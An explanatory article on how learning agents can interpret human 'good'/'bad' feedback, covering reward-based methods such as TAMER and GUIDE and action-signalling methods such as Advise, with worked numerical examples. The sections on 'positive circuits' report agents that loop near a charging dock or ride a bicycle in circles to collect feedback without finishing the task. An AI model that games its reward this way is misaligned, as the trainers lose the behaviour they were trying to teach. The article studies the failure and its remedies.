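# Positive and negative human feedback to an agent that is learning to work with people

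## What it means to praise and correct an agent that is still learning

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person trains a robot or a program by responding to what it does. In its simplest form, the person presses a "good" or "bad" button while the machine works, and the machine then changes how it acts. The person needs no programming skill. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites animal training as proof that such simple signals can teach complex behavior, since trainers have used them to teach animals to guide blind people and to locate mines in the ocean.

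Suppose a person and a robot meet head-on in a narrow workshop aisle, and each steps to their own left or right at the same moment. If their choices match, they pass; otherwise, they end up face to face again. After each meeting, the person can press "good" or "bad" on a handset, or press nothing.

Game theorists call this a coordination game. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018) describes a version with two drivers on a narrow road, in which each driver gets 10 points if both turn to the same side and 0 if they do not, so neither side is better in itself. According to *Coordination game in bidirectional flow* (2017), pedestrians whose choices clash have to find agreement by trial and error. The robot also has to find agreement this way.

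### The vocabulary, in small numbers

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent is whatever learns and chooses, which here is the robot. A *state* is a situation the agent faces, such as an empty aisle or an aisle with someone coming the other way. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state. When the robot meets a person, its two actions are going left and going right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. A robot that has not yet learned which side to choose might give each a probability of 0.5. *Reward* is the number the agent receives after acting, and standard algorithms try to maximize its total. The aisle can use the same rewards as the drivers' example, 10 for passing and 0 for a block.

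The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts now. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

The *action value*, Q, is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the person steps right in 8 meetings out of 10, and each meeting ends after one step, so there is nothing to discount. For the robot, stepping right then has a Q of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and stepping left has a Q of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The value of the state, V, is the average of these under the robot's policy: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

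The *advantage* of an action, A = Q − V, measures how much better the action is than what the agent would achieve on average in the same situation. For the undecided robot, it is +3 for right and −3 for left.

The advantage therefore depends on the policy as well as the action. Once the robot has learned to step right 9 times in 10, V rises to 7.4, and the advantage of stepping right drops from +3 to +0.6. The step is as good as before, but it is less of an improvement on what the robot usually does.

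### What a button press leaves out

A person who presses "good" or "bad" gives the agent *evaluative feedback*, a signal that grades its behaviour without indicating what to do instead. The person is the *trainer*, and the feedback's *valence* is positive for praise and negative for criticism. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists systems that take evaluative feedback as a number between −1 and 1, as either +1 or −1, as the word "Bravo!", or as a label, "correct" or "wrong". Some of these systems detect it in speech, gestures or electrical signals from the brain.

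Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy also separates evaluative feedback from other kinds of teaching. In a demonstration, the teacher carries out the task, for instance by steering the robot down the aisle by remote control. An instruction ("step right") comes before the action and names it. Corrective feedback comes afterwards and names the action that the robot should have taken. Evaluative feedback also comes afterwards, but only rates what the robot did. The difference between corrective and evaluative feedback looks small when the robot can only step left or right, since "bad" after a step to the left seems to leave only the right. But if the robot can also stop and wait, "bad" doesn't show which of the other two actions the trainer had in mind.

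Evaluative feedback gives the agent less detail, but it makes the trainer's job easier. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), someone who cannot demonstrate a task can usually still recognise good behaviour. When the person can demonstrate the task, adding evaluative feedback may still help the agent outperform the demonstrator.

Many people know human feedback in another form, the comparison. Developers of language models commonly show a person two finished answers and ask which is better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call such a judgement relative, and a plain good or bad absolute. In one of their running examples, the owner of a household robot might complain about how it handled the duster, which is absolute feedback, or remark that it used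 the duster far better than the previous time, which is relative. Metz and colleagues class both as evaluation, as do Najar and Chetouani, but a learner gets different information from each. A comparison ranks two pieces of behaviour without showing whether either was good. With a press in the aisle, the trainer judges a single piece of behaviour but doesn't tell the learner what standard they applied.

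### A partner who changes too

So far the person has stepped right 8 times in 10 whatever the robot did, but real people adjust. In *joint learning*, a person and an agent share a task and each changes in response to the other. The aisle then becomes a repeated game. At every meeting the person and the robot each pick a side, the person decides whether to press a button, and either of them may act differently next time. Both the side the person tends to choose and the way they use the buttons can change over time.

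Researchers have no settled name for this arrangement. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed studies published before 2024 and found authors using "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, although the terms can mean different things. In about 84% of the studies they sorted by direction of adaptation, the human and the agent adapted to each other.

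When a partner's behaviour changes, the robot's correct action can change too. For example, after a few blocked meetings the person might start to favour the left, stepping right only 3 times in 10.

| Person steps right | Robot steps right | Q of right | Q of left | V | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 5 in 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | +3 | −3 |
| 8 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | +0.6 | −5.4 |
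| 3 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 3 | 7 | 3.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |

The robot's behavior is the same in the last two rows, but stepping right goes from slightly better than its average to slightly worse. If the person moved over to accommodate the robot just as the robot was learning to accommodate the person, the two could keep blocking each other.

The technical term for such a moving target is non-stationarity. A single learner in a stable environment only has to settle on one best strategy. Most of what researchers know about that case no longer holds when two or more agents learn side by side, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the problem to the other party's own learning, which has a structure and a direction, unlike random noise that an algorithm could easily approximate.

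*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) provides recent evidence that people do adapt in this way. It compared human and AI players in a card game that depends on coordinating with a partner. Humans were the only group whose success rate rose consistently over the game with all five types of partner. Most pairings with an AI player instead became more accurate but slower, or faster but less accurate. The study didn't measure praise, so it doesn't show how people's button presses would have changed during the game. It does show that a team can improve because the person has adapted, which makes joint results an unreliable measure of what the agent has learned.

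### Cobot and its 254 trainers

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early agent that learned from praise and punishment by many users. The agent, also called Cobot, took part as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, including raising a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other and staying silent. Anyone could type the commands "reward" or "punish" in response. Hugs and spanks also counted, but with less weight. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), a longer account of the project by the same team, mentions that many users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from either.

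The software treated all of this as reward in the standard sense. It credited each signal to Cobot's latest self-initiated action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Cobot also answered people who addressed it, and some users rewarded or punished those replies. The software then credited their signals to the wrong action. The designers had the software learn separate values for each user and blend the policies of everyone in the room, so that a few enthusiasts could not control Cobot's behavior.

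Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 self-initiated actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly. 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to chance. The most active user gave feedback 594 times. For that user, the policy learned to choose "roll calls", a local word game, with probability 0.99, in line with what the user had rewarded.

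Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in an ordinary reinforcement-learning experiment would be a sign of failure. Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that tastes change, and a trick that amuses people when it is new can come to irritate them. The other is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. The direct evidence for the second explanation is that two dedicated trainers gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. This is a small sample, from an experiment that its designers considered virtually impossible to repeat, but it exposes a real difficulty, because an agent can receive less praise as it improves if satisfied users stop giving feedback.

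### What does the press mean?

The same thing can happen in the aisle. The robot has learned to step right, the person steps right too, and after twenty smooth passes the person stops pressing "good". The robot then has to decide how to interpret the lack of feedback.

If a press is a reward, stepping right used to earn something and now earns nothing, so a robot that maximises reward has less reason to keep doing it. If a press is a statement about which action is correct, the twenty earlier presses are still evidence for stepping right, and silence need not weaken that evidence. If a press is a judgement of the step compared with the robot's current behaviour, we should expect silence once the robot always steps right, because the step is no longer an improvement and its advantage is exactly 0.

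The readings lead to different learning rules. An agent can add up the presses and seek more of them, revise the odds that each action is correct, or use each press directly to raise or lower the probability of what it just did. Researchers have organised much of the field around this choice. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) compares methods by how they interpret the trainer's signal, and *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) uses three categories from an earlier survey, named interactive shaping, learning from categorical feedback and learning from policy feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still uses this division, separating systems that maximise the reward they predict a human would give, systems that treat feedback as a label on the policy, and systems that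 treat it as an advantage.

In joint learning, a press may not be about the robot, though all three readings assume it is. For example, a person who has stepped right all morning might step left by mistake, walk into the robot and press "bad" in annoyance, even though the robot had correctly stepped right.

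## The first view: feedback is a reward for the agent to maximise

The simplest way to handle a button press is to turn it into a number, such as +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and give that number to the agent as reward. Cobot worked this way in 2000, and so do many later systems.

The main argument for this reading is that the designer has to assume very little about the trainer. To read a press as a statement about the correct action, the designer needs an estimate of how often trainers are wrong. To read it as a judgement of the agent's current behaviour, the designer has to assume that trainers keep that behaviour in mind. Treating the press as reward requires neither, and works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trainer may also have less to do. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that a trainer could in principle reward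 only arrival at a goal and leave the route to the agent. The agent might then find a better route than the trainer knew, or a new one when the old one is blocked. If a task already has its own reward, such as the 10 points for passing in the aisle, the designer can add the person's number to it.

### Adding presses to the task reward

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that stores an estimate of Q for every action in every state and corrects the estimate after each step. With human feedback included, the correction is:

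Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action the agent took, r is the task reward and h is the trainer's signal. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

In the aisle, suppose the robot's estimate for stepping right is 8 and α is 0.1. The robot steps right, the two pass, and the person presses "good". The meeting is over, so there is no future term, and the estimate moves to 8 + 0.1 × (10 + 1 − 8) = 8.3. Without the press it would have moved to 8.2. If the person steps right 8 times in 10 and praises every pass, the estimate settles around 8.8. When the praise stops, it drifts back towards 8. The task reward alone keeps it far above the 2 for stepping left, so the robot keeps stepping right.

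*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an agent of this kind, which Thomaz and Breazeal built for a virtual kitchen. The agent maximised the discounted total of the trainer's signals and the environment's reward.

The designer has to choose how many points a press is worth, which is difficult because nothing in the task shows the right value. For example, a person might press "bad" in annoyance after a collision that was their own fault. If "bad" is worth −1, the robot's estimate for stepping right falls from 8 to 7.1, barely below the 7.2 that the collision alone would have produced, so the trainer has almost no influence. If "bad" is worth −20, the estimate falls to 5.2, and a few misdirected presses can undo what the robot had correctly learned.

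### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will press

Knox and Stone thought that human feedback and task reward carry different information and that a designer should not merge them. Their alternative was TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent ignores the task reward. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and at every time step it does the following:

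1. It checks whether any feedback has arrived since the previous step. If none has, it leaves its model alone.
2. If feedback has arrived, it compares the signal with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It predicts the feedback for each action now available and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The TAMER agent does not add up future feedback, so in reinforcement learning terms its discount factor is 0. Knox and Stone designed it this way because they believed that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead before pressing the button. Each press therefore labels recent behaviour, and the agent only has to fit a function to the labelled examples. This is much easier than learning from an ordinary reward, which can arrive so long after the action that earned it that the agent has to work out which of many earlier choices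 deserves the credit.

TAMER also does not need random experiments to discover new actions. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for the action that received it, and once another action has the highest prediction, the agent tries that one instead.

Reaction time complicates the labelling. In Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second, people could respond to single moves. Knox and Stone's other test was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had already taken another action by the time anyone could press a key. In this case, TAMER spreads each signal over several recent steps. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and each step gets credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

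For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends. That step is too recent to have caused the press and gets no credit. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, which overlaps that 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds, so it gets 0.25. The two steps before that fall wholly inside the window and get 0.375 each. The credits add up to 1, and the agent corrects its predictions for the three steps in proportion to their credit.

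Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best comparable learner without a trainer cleared 5 lines at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other algorithms without a trainer, which searched directly for good policies, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better than a standard algorithm tuned for the long run during the first five episodes, after which the two were about level.

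That pattern suggests using both signals, as Knox and Stone (2010) did in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned first from a trainer and then from the task reward, and outperformed both TAMER alone and reinforcement learning alone.

Agents that treat feedback as reward can interpret silence in different ways. In TAMER, Knox and Stone had the agent skip the update when no press arrived, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention or might have left satisfied. A robot in the aisle with this rule would keep predicting praise for stepping right, even after the person had stopped pressing. In their 2014 grid-world experiments, however, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step, so silence counted as zero and lowered the predictions.

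### Why an agent might avoid the goal

TAMER considers only the next press. Most reinforcement learning looks further ahead, and with human feedback this can go badly wrong.

Suppose a trainer is teaching the robot to go to a charging dock at the end of the aisle, and the episode ends when it arrives. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the dock and −0.5 for each step away. When the robot is one step from the dock, it can finish and collect +1, or it can step back for −0.5 and forward again for +1. The second option gives it a net gain of 0.5 and leaves it still one step from the dock.

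If the robot repeats this forever, its discounted total is

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (−0.5 + γ)/(1 − γ²)

because each lap is worth −0.5 + γ at its start, and each lap starts two steps after the previous one. Finishing is worth 1 whatever the discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping forever | Value of finishing | A reward-maximising robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | finishes |
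| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | finishes |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1 | finishes |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | loops |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | loops |

Looping is worth more than docking when −0.5 + γ > 1 − γ², which holds when γ is above about 0.82. The robot then keeps looping, because every lap brings it back to the same choice with the same rewards. To prevent this at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to give a reward of more than 24.6 for docking. At γ = 1 the value of looping is infinite, so no finite reward for docking would be enough.

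This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in feedback. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called it the "positive circuits" problem and connected it to human trainers. Programmers had already run into the problem with rewards they wrote themselves. Bahrpeyma recounts the standard example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. Their learning agent got extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles instead.

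The trainer at the dock gave ordinary feedback, praising every step towards the goal and criticising every step away from it. The only problem was that the praise was stronger than the criticism. If a step back had earned −1, the loop would have lost value at every discount factor below 1.

Unfortunately, people tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone reviewed 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car, and found that 45 had given more positive than negative feedback in total and one had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen experiment, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of the session, when the agent generally performed worst.

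### How far ahead should the agent look?

According to Knox and Stone, designers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9. The usual settings are therefore on the wrong side of the threshold at the dock. Designers who used human feedback had generally chosen lower values, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen agent, but nobody had noted or explained the pattern. Knox and Stone tested whether the lower values were justified.

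Knox and Stone froze each of the feedback models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used its predictions as reward. A learning algorithm then maximised that reward for 4,000 episodes at a range of discount factors (γ). The car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit, the worst possible result, with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet for every model the car collected more predicted feedback per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the feedback total was a poor measure of performance on the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each was looping through roughly the same states.

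These trainers had taught an agent that considered only the next press, and they might have behaved differently with one that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train a simulated robot live, and each person's robot used one of five discount factors (γ). The robot had to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. Success was highest at γ = 0 and fell as γ rose. The differences between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain because each group had only seven to ten people.

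The trainers adapted their feedback. At γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than criticism, whereas at 0.99 and above, most gave more criticism than praise. One person in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But the trainers didn't adapt enough to avoid positive cycles, since the feedback of 35 of the 42 still contained at least one.

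A discount factor near zero avoids the trap, but the agent then considers only the next piece of feedback. It can learn what to do in each situation but not the purpose of the task, so the trainer has to correct it move by move. That is a lot to ask of someone who also has their own work to do.

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to let the agent keep receiving feedback after it reached the goal. In the maze, reaching the water had ended the episode and cut off all further feedback, which in effect penalised the agent for succeeding. In a continuing version of the task, reaching the water sent the robot back to the start instead. The same change would work at the dock. If arriving starts a new run in which every step forward earns +1, finishing repeatedly is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, while going back and forth is still worth only 2.1.

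Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 trainers after exclusions. Success no longer depended on the discount factor, as long as it was below 1. Agents that looked further ahead now had the advantages expected under the reward view. The agents that had learned the route were started from each of ten cells off the best path. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When the best path was blocked near the end, 9 of those 19 found another way, as did one agent trained at 0.9 and one trained at 1, but none trained below 0.9. These agents had learned something about where the water was, not just a sequence of moves.

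The success depended on a very small maze, in which the agent could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate on situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone imitated this by having the agent plan outwards from its current position, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250, even in the continuing task. They again suspected that the mostly positive feedback was the cause. Because all values started at 0, it gave visited cells higher values than unvisited ones, so the agent stayed near the cells it had visited.

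A trainer who knows about the problem might try giving only criticism, so that the agent hurries to end the episode. This works if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water, so a robot trying only to escape criticism should head for the pit. When reaching either one ended the episode, the agent with the weaker planning method did better than the one with the stronger method, probably because it was worse at finding loops that earn reward. This is an uncomfortable result for a method based on maximising reward, because it means that an agent that is better at maximising can be worse at learning what the trainer is trying to teach.

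In 2014 Knox and Stone recommended near-zero discounting for practical use, and saw longer-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a goal for research.

### A form of reward that cannot create loops

Reward designers have a well-known remedy for loops. Adding extra reward to guide an agent is known as *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several notorious shaping failures to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state a number, its *potential* Φ, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

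F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the designer sets the potential for the robot near the dock at 5 one step away, 4 two steps away and 0 at the end of the episode. At γ = 0.9, stepping back then earns 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × 5 − 4 = +0.5. Looping forever gives a discounted total of −5. Finishing earns 0.9 × 0 − 5, which is also −5. The intermediate potentials cancel out, so every course of action from a given state earns the same total extra reward, and only the task reward determines which is best. The extra reward can still help, because it reaches the agent sooner than the reward for a distant goal.

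This guarantee that the best policy stays the best is called *policy invariance*. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, which is that any change to the reward without this form, other than rescaling, can make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

Ordinary button presses don't have this form, as the dock example shows. At γ = 0.9, one pair of potentials reproduces the trainer's −0.5 and +1: about −2.1 one step from the dock and −2.9 two steps away. But with those potentials, the reward for the last step into the dock has to be 2.1, equal to the value of looping forever, and the trainer gave only 1. To satisfy the condition, a trainer would have to know the agent's discount factor, work out the value of every possible detour, and set each press accordingly.

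People's standards can also change, but the classical guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed during learning. Theorists have extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time, though the signal must still be a difference of potentials. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review finds little theory on how changing signals interact with the neural networks and stored experience of modern systems.

A more basic limit is that potential-based shaping helps only an agent that already has a task reward. The theorem guarantees that the added guidance will not change which policy is best for the task. When the person's feedback is the only reward, feedback in this form would give every policy the same total, so the agent could not learn from it which policy is best.

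### From key presses to continuous scores

TAMER's original model was a weighted sum of features. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues published in 2018, replaced it with a neural network so that the agent could handle richer inputs. The agent still chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

In 2024, *GUIDE*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, returned to adding human feedback to the task reward. Trainers moved a mouse pointer over a window to rate how well the agent was doing, which gave a score between −1 and +1 at every step. The software shifted the scores by a fixed delay of one or two seconds, depending on the game, and added them to the game's own reward. Fifty adults with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms took part. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier studies usually had fewer than ten participants, who often included the designers.

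The agents played three games from images: a version of bowling, a search for treasure in a partly hidden maze, and a chase after a hider that followed a fixed script. People gave feedback for about ten minutes while a separate network learned to imitate their scores. That network then took over as trainer for another ten minutes.

In bowling, all the methods performed about equally. In the two maze games, GUIDE had a success rate up to 30 percentage points higher than the same algorithm without human feedback, and reached that algorithm's level in half the time. It also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 50 percentage points. The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't isolate the value of continuous scores, because the Deep TAMER agents learned from human feedback alone, while GUIDE's agents also had the game's reward.

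GUIDE used a discount factor of 0.99, which the earlier experiments suggest would lead to loops. The task reward probably prevented them. In both maze games, the agent lost 1 point per step and gained 10 for reaching the target. Since a trainer's score could never exceed +1, the combined reward for any step short of the target was at most 0, so the agent could not increase its total reward by looping. Each episode also lasted at most 15 seconds. The results therefore support human feedback as a supplement to a well-designed task reward, but they don't show that a far-sighted agent can safely maximise human feedback on its own.

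Trainers' results varied a good deal. The 15 who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, trained better agents than the group as a whole.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, then examined the scores themselves and found that one person often gave very different scores to similar stretches of play, especially in the maze games. They attribute this to shifting standards, as when a trainer rewards exploring at first but later expects the agent to head for the target. Inattention could also cause the variation, and a plot of scores cannot rule it out. Either way, a network trained to reproduce the raw scores learns from contradictory examples.

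Pref-GUIDE turns the scores into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds of feedback, on the assumption that the person's standard hardly changes in that time. It then pairs each clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs, and marks the higher-scoring clip of each pair as the preferred one. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records a tie. A reward model then learns to assign each clip a number r so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

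e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Adding the same amount to every r leaves this probability unchanged, so a trainer's general generosity, which causes the positive cycles, does not affect the comparisons. But the comparisons also cannot show where zero should be. In a task that ends at the goal, the zero point determines whether continuing is worth more than finishing, so the designer still has to set it in some other way, such as by adding a penalty for each step.

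Ji and Chen reused the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers, along with the partly trained agents, and changed only what happened after the trainers had left. The new reward models beat GUIDE's in all three games when they used feedback from the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, but did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt when they used feedback from all 50. Removing either the five-second window or the allowance for ties made the agents perform worse, which supports the idea that people are more consistent over short periods.

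Another version had the 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips, and trained a new model on the averaged votes. It gave the best results in every game and with every group of trainers Ji and Chen used. In both maze games it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. But the vote needs dozens of people to judge the same task, and a robot that shares an aisle with one person has only that person's scores to learn from.

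## The second view: feedback says which action is right

The robot at the charging dock looped because it added up presses and tried to collect more. On the second view, called *action-signalling*, a press of "good" is evidence about which action the trainer wants. The agent uses it to update its estimate of which action is right, and has no reason to seek more presses for their own sake.

Human learning gives some support to this reading. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen does not care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. If he had only wanted the praise, he would have had no reason to continue. Ho and colleagues argue that people take praise as information about an action, and that information stays useful after the praise ends. The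 robot in the aisle likewise needs to keep using what it has learned after the person stops pressing "good".

The second view also makes the trainer's job simpler, because the trainer can judge each action separately. If presses are rewards, the trainer has to make the criticism for a mistake outweigh all the praise for repairing it, as Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*.

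Nor does the designer have to decide how many points a press is worth, only how often the trainer's presses are correct.

### From presses to a probability

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into an algorithm called Advise. *Policy shaping* is their name for using feedback as information about the policy, without first converting it into a reward.

Advise needs one number about the trainer, the consistency C. This is the probability that feedback is correct, meaning "good" for a right action and "bad" for a wrong one. Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer knows the right answer and that noise corrupts some labels before they reach the agent.

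Suppose C is 0.8, and the robot has received three "good" presses and one "bad" for stepping right. If stepping right is correct, the probability of that sequence is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The presses are 16 times as likely if stepping right is correct. If the odds were even before the feedback, the probability that stepping right is correct is now 16/17, or about 0.94.

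The general formula uses Δ, the number of positive signals for an action minus the number of negative ones:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is 2, which gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 again. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so twelve "good" presses and ten "bad" ones would give the same answer. Each "good" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 for this trainer, and each "bad" divides them by 4. For a trainer with C = 0.55 the multiplier is only about 1.2, and at C = 0.5 it is 1, so the presses change nothing.

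Silence does not change Δ, so when the satisfied person in the aisle stops pressing, the robot's estimate stays at 0.94. Other Bayesian learners, such as those of Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), can learn from silence, depending on how the trainer uses it.

### Adding the agent's own experience

An agent with a task reward also learns from what happens to it. Advise multiplies the two sources:

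π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Here π_R(a) is the probability the agent gives to action a from its own experience, and π_F(a) is the probability from feedback. The ∝ means the agent rescales the products to add up to 1. To get π_R, Griffith and colleagues had the agent keep a range of plausible values for each Q, draw from those ranges many times, and count how often each action had the highest value.

If the robot's own experience favours the left, with probabilities of 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04. After rescaling, the probability of stepping right is 0.87, so the robot usually follows the trainer's feedback. If the probability of stepping right based on experience had been only 0.02, the combined probability would be about 0.25, and the robot would usually go left despite the praise.

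In the reviews of *Policy Shaping* published by NeurIPS, one reviewer objects that multiplying the two sources' probabilities gives them equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith's team replied that the probabilities already reflect each source's reliability. A trainer with C near 0.5 produces nearly equal probabilities for every action, so multiplying by them barely changes the agent's own policy.

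### The general form, and why loops do no harm

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every situation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, set out a more general learner, which estimates the trainer's whole *target policy*, π\*, meaning the complete behaviour the trainer wants to teach. It has three parts:

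1. A prior, P(π\*), gives the probability of each possible target policy before any feedback.
2. A likelihood, P(f | s, a, π\*), gives the probability that the trainer would respond with feedback f to action a in state s, if π\* were the target.
3. A choice rule picks, in each state, the action with the highest total probability across all the target policies that recommend it.

After a series of presses, Bayes' rule combines the first two:

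P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

The robot can be one or two steps from the dock, and in each position it can go forward or back. That makes four possible target policies, each with a prior of 0.25. From one step away, the robot goes back, and a trainer with C = 0.8 presses "bad". The probabilities of the two policies that go forward from there rise to 0.4 each, and those of the other two fall to 0.1 each. The robot now assigns a probability of 0.8 to forward being the right action from that position.

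The prior can also let the robot apply what it learns in one situation to others. If the robot starts by assuming that the person probably wants it to keep to the same side in every aisle, a press in one aisle is evidence about which side the person prefers in all of them.

In Ho and colleagues' version, feedback can take any value from −1 to +1. Strong praise changes the estimate more than mild praise, and a neutral response of 0 does not change it.

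Suppose the robot starts looping at the dock. Each lap contains one step back, which the trainer marks as wrong. After three laps, the odds are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1, that stepping back from that position is wrong. The trainer also praises each step forward from two steps away, but an action-signalling learner doesn't calculate the value of the loop, so it doesn't treat that praise as a reason to go back there. Each lap therefore gives it stronger evidence for finishing, whereas the same loop trapped the reward-maximising robot.

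The protection depends on the trainer judging the move itself. Some people, including a large group of Ho and colleagues' participants, praise a learner for being in a permitted place, whichever way it is heading. At the dock, that trainer would also press "good" for the step back, and the robot would treat stepping back as the right action.

### Tests with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program gave the feedback in place of a human trainer, so the researchers could control how often the agent received feedback and how often that feedback was right. They compared Advise with three methods, including ordinary reward shaping, that first convert feedback into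 points.

The table shows total reward over 300 games. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the same agent without a trainer, and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Simulated feedback | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, best of the other three | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| After 1 action in 10, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
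| After half of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| After every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

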